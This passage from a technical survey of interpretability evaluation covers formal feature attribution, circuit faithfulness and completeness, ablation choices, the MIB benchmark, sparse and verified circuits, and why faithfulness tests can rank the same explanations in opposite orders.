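A user who receives {C, D} as a minimal explanation doesn't learn that A alone would have been enough. One remedy is to report several sets, as Carter and colleagues and LENS do. Another is to summarise them, as Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) do in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*. They define a feature's formal feature attribution as the share of all subset-minimal sufficient sets that contain it.

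One example is a model that predicts whether a person earns less than $50,000. For one person there are two minimal sets of features, {education, hours worked} and {education, marital status}. Education is in both sets and gets a score of 1, while hours worked and marital status are in one set each and get 0.5. LIME and SHAP's estimated Shapley values also gave credit to the person's family relationship, which is in neither set.

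Shapley values of the score should give credit to a feature that changes the score, even if it never decides the label, though Yu and colleagues treat that credit as a mistake. In the review, C supplies 3 of the 12 points but is in no minimal set at a threshold of 5.

| Standard for the review | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Score of at least 4, weighted by set size | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
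| Score of at least 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Score of at least 11 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

At the threshold of 4, the plain version makes D as important as A, although D adds 1 point and A can add 8. Yu and colleagues' weighted version divides the credit for each set among its members, so a feature gets less credit from a larger set. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) identifies the two versions with the Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices, measures from cooperative game theory. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) calls the plain version an unbiased measure of influence, but treating all minimal sets equally is itself a choice about how to share credit.

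Computing these shares exactly requires every minimal set. Algorithms find them by using contrastive sets, the minimal sets of features whose change can flip the label. For the review these are {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}. Each contrastive set shares at least one member with every sufficient set, since otherwise the label could flip while a sufficient set stayed fixed. Yu and colleagues' search repeats four steps:

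1. Propose a minimal set that shares a member with every sufficient set found so far.
2. Check whether changing the proposed features can flip the label.
3. If it can, record a contrastive set.
4. If it can't, the remaining features must contain a new sufficient set, which greedy deletion extracts.

The search can stop at any time and report the shares so far, an approach also used in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023). But stopping early can mislead, since A gets a share of 0 if the search on the review has found only {C, D} and {B}.

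Even a complete list of minimal sets can give odd shares when features depend on one another. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that ignoring this dependence can greatly increase the number of redundant minimal sets. They remove the redundant ones by comparing coverage, the set of inputs that each explanation explains. If A and B always occur together, {A} and {B} explain the same reviews, so one of them is redundant. Keeping only {A} and {C, D} raises the shares of C and D from 1/3 to 1/2, although the classifier is the same.

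## The three tests applied to features inside a network

An explanation can name parts of the network, such as attention heads, neurons or sparse autoencoder features, instead of parts of the input. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which contain the neurons, process each token separately. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so some researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites one of the model's internal vectors as a sum of learned directions, called features, with only a few active at once.

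Researchers usually draw the network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a part of this graph. To test it, researchers ablate components, which means overwriting their values while the network runs. This leaves the input intact, with no deleted words or blacked-out patches, but later layers can still receive vectors unlike any they received in training.

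### Circuit faithfulness and circuit completeness

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, evaluate a circuit C in a model M with two ratios. Let m be the score, and let ∅ be the network with every component ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

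To measure faithfulness, the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, and the ideal score is 1. To measure completeness, the researcher ablates only the circuit, and the ideal score is 0, so a lower score means a more complete circuit.

These are the earlier tests of rationales on a new scale. With T = m(M) − m(∅),

$$\text{sufficiency gap} = (1 - \text{faithfulness})\,T, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = (1 - \text{completeness})\,T.$$

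Suppose a small network scores the four-word review with one component per word. It gives 8 points if component A or B is active, plus 3 for C and 1 for D. Ablating a component has the same effect as deleting its word.

| Circuit | Score of the circuit alone | Faithfulness | Score without the circuit | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, C} | 11 | 0.92 | 9 | 0.75 |
| {A, B} | 8 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
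| {A, B, C} | 11 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.08 |
| {A, B, C, D} | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As before, {A, C} does well on its own, but removing it leaves B as a substitute. The whole network, in the last row, gets the ideal result on both ratios, so circuits, like rationales, need a separate test of minimality.

Causal scrubbing, a stricter test that Redwood Research published in 2022, has the same weakness. The researcher first states which differences between inputs each component should ignore. The test then replaces each component's value with its value on another input that differs only in those ways. If the explanation is right, all the replacements together preserve the model's behaviour. But an explanation in which every component uses every detail of the input allows no replacements, so it always passes. One remedy is to penalise larger explanations. Another is to let an adversary restore components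 that are unimportant according to the explanation and see whether the output changes much. Causal scrubbing also takes a lot of computation because it follows each path through the network separately. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small

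Much of this practice goes back to *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studies how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the word after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed a drink to" should be "Mary". The score is the logit for the correct name minus the logit for the repeated one, and it averages 3.56 over many such sentences. Working back from the output, the researchers assembled a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that one name appears twice, others turn attention away from that name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

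"Interpretability in the Wild" ablated a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This keeps grammatical information but removes the information about which name is repeated. The circuit alone scored 0.46 less than the full model, so it kept 87% of the full model's score.

That figure couldn't show whether anything was missing. When the researchers ablated all the name movers at once, the score fell by only 5%, because backup heads that normally do other things took over the copying. They therefore defined completeness more strictly than Marks and colleagues later did. With F for the average score, the difference

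$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every set K of components in the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the model should react alike to the same damage. In the review network, {A, C, D} scores the full 12 points, but ablating A leaves the circuit with 4 points and the model with 12.

A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets K to check them all, so the researchers tried random sets, whole groups of heads with the same role, and a greedy search for the worst case. Random sets and groups gave small differences between the circuit and the model. The greedy search found differences of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's score, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. The easier versions were still useful because they showed that a simpler circuit was incomplete. That circuit left out the backup heads and the two heads that work against the right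 answer, yet its score came within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's.

The minimality test looks at one component v at a time. The component passes if there is some set K of other components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set K is there because of redundancy. In the review network, ablating A from the full circuit changes nothing, but once B is gone, ablating A costs 8 points. A passes, and so does B. The full circuit {A, B, C, D} therefore counts as minimal here, although it isn't subset-minimal, since {A, C, D} alone also scores 12. This test shows that every component can contribute, and doesn't show that the circuit is as small as it could be.

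In GPT-2 small, every head in the circuit changed the score by at least 1% of its original value for some K. This standard is lenient because the researchers chose K separately for each head, yet some heads only just met it.

The researchers also used the circuit to devise a way to make the model fail. The circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they instead added a sentence with the already repeated name, as a control, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit.

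### Statistical tests

Is 87% a good result? Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such judgements with statistical tests. Their three strict tests are:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs.
- Independence: after the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full model's performance.
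- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should change the score more than removing a useless edge usually does.

The minimality test compares each edge in a circuit with useless edges. Shi and colleagues create these by adding a random path to the circuit, which they call "inflating" it, and then remove one of the new edges. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the score changes when an edge doesn't matter. Removing a real edge must change the score by a larger amount than 90% of these removals do, with a correction for the number of edges tested.

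The three tests were applied to six published circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known algorithms, and both passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The name-completion circuit and a "greater-than" circuit, which picks a year later than a given one, failed all three.

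Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the name-completion circuit and about 50% from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness, so neither circuit was minimal. This doesn't contradict the earlier result for GPT-2 small, which concerned heads rather than edges and allowed a different K for each head.

Two more flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones. The name-completion and greater-than circuits were both more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, so their scores weren't luck. Tests that ablate the circuit were harder to interpret, because for the same two tasks, ablating it did more damage than ablating the entire model. This can happen when some components lower the answer's score. If the review network had a component E that subtracted 3 points, ablating the other four would leave a score of −3, while ablating everything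 would leave 0. Shi and colleagues saw the effect when they replaced the ablated values with values from a matched prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They conclude that ablating the circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

A circuit passes the strict equivalence and independence tests when they detect no problem, so too little data makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often these tests miss a real failure.

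### How ablation choices change the score

Miller and colleagues compared the procedures in seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The choices include what value replaces a component:

- Zero is simple, but later components may rely on a typical nonzero value.
- The mean over a set of reference prompts removes what varies between those prompts and keeps what they share.
- A value from one other prompt, known as resampling, does the same without averaging.
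- Random noise can push the network far from its normal state.

Researchers must also choose whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. A circuit may include a head only at certain token positions, in which case the researcher must decide whether to ablate it at the others.

Depending on these choices, the score for the name-completion circuit ranged from well below the original 87% to well above 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ignoring token positions also lowered the score. Ablating edges gave higher scores than ablating nodes. Ablating edges at specific positions gave a median well over 100%, which is awkward because this version most closely matches the circuit as described. The number of reference prompts used to compute the mean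 also affected the score.

The order of averaging also changed the faithfulness score. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average score by the model's gives 89%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. *Interpretability in the Wild* uses the first method. The second gave substantially higher figures, with a few prompts reaching tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore hide prompts on which the circuit scores far above or far below the full model.

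The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct, as in a compiled transformer that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The correct circuit includes this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but can omit it under resampling, which puts the same positions back. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the name-completion circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation suits one who takes that as given.

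### Scores above 100% and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

A faithfulness above 1 means that the components outside the circuit were, on balance, lowering the score. The full review network, which includes the opposing component E, scores 9. The circuit {A, B, C, D} scores 12 alone, so its faithfulness is 12/9, or about 1.33, and it misrepresents the model by leaving E out.

Whether that counts against a circuit depends on its purpose. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, observe that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals, finding the components that help with a task and finding every component that affects it. The benchmark has a separate measure for each. Both use the faithfulness f of a series of circuits, where C_k contains a share k of the network's edges:

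$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, and the best circuit–model distance (CMD) is 0. The benchmark evaluates circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the results with straight lines. Using many sizes avoids having to choose a cut-off, and a method does well only if its small circuits are good.

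The two measures can give conflicting results. In the table, each method adds the five components of the review network in a different order, and every component counts as a fifth of the network.

| Order | Faithfulness after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 components | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D, B, E | 0.89, 1.22, 1.33, 1.33, 1 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| A, C, E, D, B | 0.89, 1.22, 0.89, 1, 1 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
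| E, A, C, D, B | −0.33, 0.56, 0.89, 1, 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Leaving E until last gives the best CPR, but adding it earlier gives a better CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) raises a problem with CMD that the third order illustrates. A method that correctly identifies a strong opposing component may add it before the components it opposes, which lowers faithfulness. CMD was meant to reward finding such components, but here the method that found E first gets the worst CMD.

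Comparing the sizes of circuits of heads and circuits of neurons also requires a common unit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges and a single neuron as a small fraction of the edges leaving its block.

Mueller and colleagues tested language models with up to 8 billion parameters on name completion, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions. They ablated a component by giving it the value it had on a fixed counterfactual prompt, such as the same question with the answers in another order. The best circuits came from methods that estimate each component's effect from gradients and from methods that learn which components to keep.

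### Sparse feature circuits and circuits of neurons

Marks and colleagues built their circuits from autoencoder features. The autoencoder rewrites an internal vector x as

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon,$$

where v_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is how active it is, b is a constant and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Because the error term is part of the sum, the rewritten network computes exactly what the original does, and a circuit can include error terms as nodes. To choose nodes, they estimated the effect of replacing each one from the gradient of the score, averaged over ten points between the original value and the replacement.

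One experiment tested Pythia-70M, a small language model, on choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the model's behaviour, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the behaviour, whereas eliminating it by ablating neurons took hundreds of them.

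Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because early components respond to specific words that may not appear in the test sentences. Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so these terms carry real information. A short list of readable features may depend on a few unreadable nodes like these. A circuit of 86 nodes, chosen to be small enough to label by hand, had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

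The features were useful for editing, however. Marks and colleagues started with a classifier meant to predict a person's profession that had learned to rely on gender. A human evaluator inspected the features in its circuit and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5% on balanced data, and accuracy on gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

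The large advantage over neurons depends on what counts as a neuron. The earlier comparison used the output of each MLP block, which mixes the block's neurons together. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the neurons' activations before that mixing, on the same sentences but with the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. This made circuits about 100 times smaller. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP, an attribution method that holds the network's nonlinear steps fixed while computing the gradient, closed the remaining gap. About 200 neurons then came close to a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. These circuits also need no error terms, because the neurons are already part of the model.

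Another approach is to train a model to have small circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a transformer's weights to zero during training, leaving as few as one in 1,000 nonzero. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code and searched for the smallest circuit that kept the error below a fixed level, replacing every deleted node with its average over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Ablating the circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

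The smallest circuits are simple enough to describe in full. A model closing a string must choose between a single and a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quote, another records which kind it is, and an attention head finds the first signal and copies the second. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Another circuit judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Averaging dilutes the signal in longer lists, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on them, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is stronger evidence than an ablation score, because it concerned inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit. However, the models that contain these circuits are very inefficient to train and run.

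Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, instead limited how many neurons could be active at once. In a small model trained on children's stories, 11 neurons were enough to predict "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", with a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2. For 15 further prompts, 14 circuits reached a faithfulness of 0.95 within 50 neurons, and the median was 12 neurons. Each circuit explains only one prediction, which is much easier than explaining a behaviour across many sentences. The faithfulness and completeness ratios also use the word's raw probability, without subtracting the empty network's score.

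### The in-context learning circuit

Some behaviours involve more than a dozen units. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* examines how models learn a labelling task from examples in the prompt. Each example is a sentence followed by an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar", and the model must label a new sentence. The score is the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. In Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads, middle-layer heads store the class of each sentence at its label. About 90 "reader" heads later find the labels whose class matches the new sentence. About two dozen "brake" heads make the model less likely to choose the most recent label.

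To test sufficiency, the researchers kept the named heads and replaced the outputs of all the other heads at the position where the model answers. At earlier positions in the prompt, every head ran normally. The test therefore covers only how the model reads the stored examples, and the evidence for how it stores them comes from other experiments.

With 79 heads, the circuit kept about 60% of the margin. Under resampling, the margin fell from 0.55 to 0.27 with symbols as labels and from 1.14 to 0.67 with rare words. Dividing the second margin by the first gives 49% for symbols and 59% for rare words. Subtracting the empty circuit's score before dividing, as Marks and colleagues do, gives 59% and 51%. Keeping a random set of about the same number of heads did no better than keeping none.

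The researchers later added 110 heads that matter when the labels are ordinary words. The resulting 189-head circuit had a margin higher than the intact model's by 0.89 with symbols and 1.26 with rare words. Many of the late heads still outside the circuit lower the margin, so ablating them raises it. The result is good evidence that the circuit contains enough to produce the right answer. However, the larger circuit imitates the model less closely than the smaller one did, since its margin is further from the intact model's.

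The replacement value mattered here too. When the researchers used average values from ordinary text, the margin ended between −0.79 and −0.88 whether they kept the named heads, random heads or none. These averages disturbed the network so much that the test couldn't separate good circuits from bad ones. Averages from matching prompts restored the difference, but only if the prompts also used the same pair of labels. The researchers' first version mistakenly mixed the pairs, which moved results by up to one point of margin.

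No single head was necessary. Ablating the most important one caused a drop of 0.14, while ablating 20 reader heads together caused a drop of 0.74. The researchers' explanation is that each head can write only a small amount. No head contributed more than 0.2 directly, so it takes at least seven to produce a margin of 1.3. They didn't run the minimality test from *Interpretability in the Wild*, which ablates other heads before testing each one, so some heads that look dispensable might still pass it.

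### Circuits with provable guarantees

Every result so far comes from a finite set of prompts and replacement values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a neural network verifier to cover whole ranges of both. They join the circuit and the full network into one larger network, then use the verifier to look for a proof that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount. One version of the proof covers all small changes to the input, and another covers all the values that the ablated components could take over a range of inputs.

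The experiments used small image classifiers and a circuit search that removed one component at a time. The table compares circuits checked on sampled inputs with circuits checked by the verifier. A circuit is "robust" if it stayed close to the network throughout the range of input changes.

| Images | Sampled circuits: mean size | Robust | Verified circuits: mean size | Robust | Mean time to find a verified circuit |
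|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 100% | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 100% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 100% | 180 s |

The guarantee requires only a few extra components but much more time than sampling, which took less than a second on average. Similarly, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean replacements stayed faithful over the full range of replacement values. Verifiers can't yet handle large language models, so nobody knows how often the circuits in the earlier experiments would fail in this way.

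Hadad and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of minimality weaker than subset-minimality. Their example is a network that combines six components with XOR (⊕), which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. For inputs x₁ and x₂, the components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit passes if it also always outputs x₂.

- Quasi-minimal: removing at least one of the components makes the circuit fail. The first five components meet this standard, although most of them are unnecessary.
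- Locally minimal: removing any one component makes it fail. Components 1, 2 and 3 qualify, but removing 2 and 3 together leaves a circuit that works.

Components 2 and 4 together are subset-minimal, and component 1 alone is cardinality-minimal.

The weaker standards take less computation to meet. For a network with n components, binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log n checks, while repeated passes of greedy deletion find a locally minimal one in at most about n² checks. As with rationales, a single pass guarantees a subset-minimal circuit only if adding components can never make a passing circuit fail. Opposing components break this condition. In the review network with E, suppose a circuit has to score within 1 point of the full 9. {A, D} passes with 9 points, but adding C raises the score to 12 and the circuit fails. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds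 for circuits with both kinds of guarantee if the range of replacement values covers the range of inputs and allows any combination of its parts.

A network may also have several equally good minimal circuits, as the original review network does with {A, C, D} and {B, C, D}. This complicates claims that two models share a circuit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from transformers that predict the next step of short logical proofs. When they used a fixed rule to break ties between equally scored attention heads, the top ten heads in an ordinary model and a weight-sparse one overlapped heavily. The overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random, so much of the apparent agreement had come from the rule.

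### Autoencoder features against supervised features

An autoencoder's features also need testing, since a circuit described in terms of them can only be as clear as they are. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compare these features with ones built from knowledge of the task. For name completion, the relevant facts are which name is repeated, which isn't, and which comes first. To build the feature for "Mary is the name to predict", they average an internal vector over all prompts where that is true and subtract the average over all prompts. Adding the three features for a prompt to the overall average gives a reconstruction â of the original vector a.

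The same tests then apply to any set of features. Let L be the average logit difference after an intervention, with L₀ for the untouched model and L_mean for the model with a replaced by its average. The scores are

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{L(a \leftarrow \hat{a})}{L_0}, \qquad \text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|L(a \leftarrow \bar{a} + a - \hat{a}) - L_{\text{mean}}|}{|L_0 - L_{\text{mean}}|}.$$

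To test sufficiency, the researchers run the model on the reconstruction alone. To test necessity, they remove the reconstruction and run the model on only what it missed, added to the average vector ā. If the model then does as badly as it does with ā alone, the missed part contained nothing useful, and the necessity score is 1.

Features can pass both tests even if each one mixes several facts, because the reconstruction can still be accurate. Makelov and colleagues therefore tested whether editing a few features could change one fact, such as the repeated name, without changing the others. They found that some newer kinds of autoencoder, when trained on the task's own sentences, did this about as well as the supervised features.

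The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues was less favourable to autoencoders. On its test of locating a specific concept inside a model, their features were no better than plain neurons, and a supervised method that learns where to intervene did best. The two findings are compatible, since the strongest autoencoders in the first study had an advantage from being trained on name-completion sentences. Supervised features require someone to know already which facts the model uses.

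## Why the tests rank explanations differently

An explanation of the four-word review can rank first on one test and last on another. A third attribution vector helps show this. We add the words in just one order, A, C, D, B, and credit each word with the rise in the score when it is added. This gives (8, 0, 3, 1). The Shapley vector is the average of 24 such vectors, one for each order.

The table compares the three vectors, using deletion throughout. Tests of a rationale use each vector's top two words, which are {C, D} for leave-one-out, {A, B} for Shapley and {A, C} for single-order. "Words to spare" is the number of words a rationale can lose while the remaining words still score at least 4 on their own.

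| Test | Leave-one-out (0, 0, 3, 1) | Shapley (4, 4, 3, 1) | Single order (8, 0, 3, 1) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, single removals (lower is better) | 0 | 8 | 16 | Leave-one-out |
| Infidelity, all masks (lower) | 16 | 8 | 16 | Shapley |
| Correlation, one word removed (higher) | 1.00 | −0.33 | −0.13 | Leave-one-out |
| Correlation, three words removed (higher) | −0.66 | 0.93 | 0.37 | Shapley |
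| R-squared, all masks (higher) | −0.10 | 0.45 | −0.10 | Shapley |
| LDS, all masks (higher) | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.68 | Shapley |
| Comprehensiveness, top two words (higher) | 4 | 8 | 3 | Shapley |
| AOPC (higher) | 4.6 | 6.2 | 3.8 | Shapley |
| Sufficiency gap, top two words (lower) | 8 | 4 | 1 | Single order |
| Insertion score (higher) | 6.2 | 7.8 | 8.6 | Single order |
| Entropy (lower) | 0.56 | 1.29 | 0.82 | Leave-one-out |
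| Words to spare (lower) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Leave-one-out |

The leave-one-out vector does best on both measures of length and when masks remove one word, while the Shapley vector does best when masks remove many words. The single-order vector scores best on both tests that keep the top words and worst on both tests that remove them. Counting how many tests each vector wins wouldn't show which is best overall, because some rows are nearly duplicates. For example, R-squared is infidelity over all masks on a different scale.

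We know the model completely, every test uses the same replacement rule, and we calculate every number exactly, without sampling, so the disagreement between the tests can't come from measurement error.

### Redundancy and interactions

Comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap would rank rationales identically if words never interacted. With an additive score, the rationale's points and the remaining points always add up to 12, so a rationale that removes more also leaves a smaller gap. In general, with the same replacement rule for both tests,

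$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) + \text{gap}(R) = \bigl[s(x) - s(\varnothing)\bigr] + \bigl[s(x) - s(x_R) - s(x_{\setminus R}) + s(\varnothing)\bigr].$$

The last bracket is the interaction between the rationale and the rest of the input. It is zero for {A, B} and {C, D}, so the gap and comprehensiveness add up to 12 for each. It is −8 for {A, C}, because that rationale includes one synonym and leaves out the other. Its very good gap (1) and poor comprehensiveness (3) therefore add up to only 4.

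Words that work only in combination have the opposite effect. Suppose the model gave the 8 points only when A and B were both present. Removing {A, C} would then lower the score by 11 points and removing {A, B} by only 8, so {A, C} would be more comprehensive. But {A, C} alone would score 3, against 8 for {A, B}, so {A, B} would now have the smaller gap.

More redundancy makes removal tests harder to interpret. If the review contained a third synonym, deleting any two words would leave the 8 points intact. The most comprehensive pair would be {C, D}, with a gap of 4, even though it contains none of the synonyms, which supply most of the score. {A, C} would still have a gap of only 1.

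Interactions also prevent any additive vector from predicting the score under every mask, and each of the three vectors fails on different masks. If the score were additive, all three methods would return the same vector, so no choice of masks could distinguish them.

### The choice of masks

The masks determine how often each kind of error counts. Suppose each mask removes every word independently with probability q. The leave-one-out vector then has infidelity 64q², and the Shapley vector has 32q(1 − q). The two are equal at q = 1/3. The leave-one-out vector has lower infidelity when q is below 1/3 (4 versus 6 at q = 1/4), and the Shapley vector does when q is above it.

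Attribution methods depend on similar choices. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between methods to five of them:

- what it means for a feature to be absent;
- the reference input used for comparison;
- the path from the reference to the input, for methods that add up gradients along one;
- the distribution of altered inputs;
- the quantity that a method preserves as it passes the score back through a network.

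A method tends to do well on tests that share its choices, as leave-one-out values do under single removals.

### Short lists

A length limit forces a choice between redundant features. {A, B, C} does well on both kinds of test, but it has one more word than it needs to score at least 10 alone. Dropping B leaves the sufficiency gap at 1 but cuts comprehensiveness from 11 to 3. The shortest sufficient rationale therefore shouldn't be expected to do well on comprehensiveness too.

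The rankings also depend on what counts as one item on the list. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared explanations that name single tokens, pairs of tokens, or pairs of longer spans. They built each kind from Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients, for two language models (BERT and BART) on two datasets (SNLI and FEVER), which gave 12 comparisons. They allowed every kind of explanation the same number of tokens, so that longer ones had no advantage.

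Single tokens were the most comprehensive in 7 of the 12 comparisons and spans in none, but spans were the most sufficient in 7 and single tokens in 3. Sun and colleagues suggest that spans include context words that contribute little to the prediction. In a removal test, these words take the place of more important ones, but they make the rationale more coherent when it is read alone. That is plausible for SNLI. On FEVER, spans struggled to beat randomly chosen tokens on sufficiency, so coherence can't have helped much there.

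### Three choices behind every test

Shanklin and colleagues put these differences into a common form. They write the faithfulness of an explanation e as

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega; s)\bigr].$$

Here ν determines which altered inputs to compare with the original, ℓ defines a favourable response from the model, and 𝒜 combines the results into one number. Different choices of these three parts reproduce eight published tests.

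| Test | Comparisons | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The score changes by the predicted amount | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs without random sets of n features | Larger predicted falls go with larger actual falls | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | The score falls | Mean |
| AOPC | Inputs without the top features, at several sizes | The score falls | Mean |
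| PGI | Inputs with noise in the top features | The score moves in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency gap | The rationale alone | The score stays high | Mean |
| Insertion score | The top features alone, at several sizes | The score is high | Mean |
| PGU | Inputs with noise outside the top features | The score stays still | Mean |

A test must meet four conditions to fit the form. First, the researcher can't use the model's responses to select the comparisons. Second, the assessment can use only the scores of the original and altered inputs. Third, if the test gives each comparison a single number, a more favourable response can never lower the combined result. Fourth, the explanation must affect either the comparisons or the assessment. Each reproduction of a published test must also rank every pair of explanations exactly as the published test does. ROAR doesn't fit the form because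 it retrains the model.

Some of the tests in the table are closely related. Comprehensiveness and AOPC, for example, differ only in the comparisons they make. The size of an attribution matters in infidelity and faithfulness correlation because these tests treat attributions as predictions. It does not matter in the other six, which use only the order of the features.

The four conditions don't exclude bad tests. A reversed version of comprehensiveness, which rewards a rationale when removing it leaves the score unchanged, would satisfy all of them. The framework shows a researcher's choices but doesn't justify them. Shanklin and colleagues say the justification has to come from how people will use the explanation, and they work through the case of credit denial notices.

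### Proof that the rankings can reverse

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse one another's rankings of explanations, even for one model and one input. Their model has four features and scores 20 when all are present. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Infidelity is calculated from single removals, and each rationale contains the two features with the highest attributions.

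| Attribution vector | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency gap (lower) | Comprehensiveness (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | {1, 2} | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | {2, 3} | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | {3, 4} | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each vector is best on one test. The vector (12, 3, 2, 1) matches the single removals perfectly, but its rationale, features 1 and 2, has the worst gap because those two features together score only 1 point without the others. Adding feature 3 raises the score to 19, and adding feature 4 instead raises it to 18. For every pair of tests, the table contains two explanations that the tests rank in opposite orders.

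The model in the example is not erratic, since adding a feature never lowers its score and dividing all the numbers by 20 turns the score into a probability. In the table that opens this discussion, the review classifier produces the same three reversals with only a pair of synonyms. The proof shows that reversals are possible, but experiments are needed to find out how often they occur.

### Underspecified or badly measured

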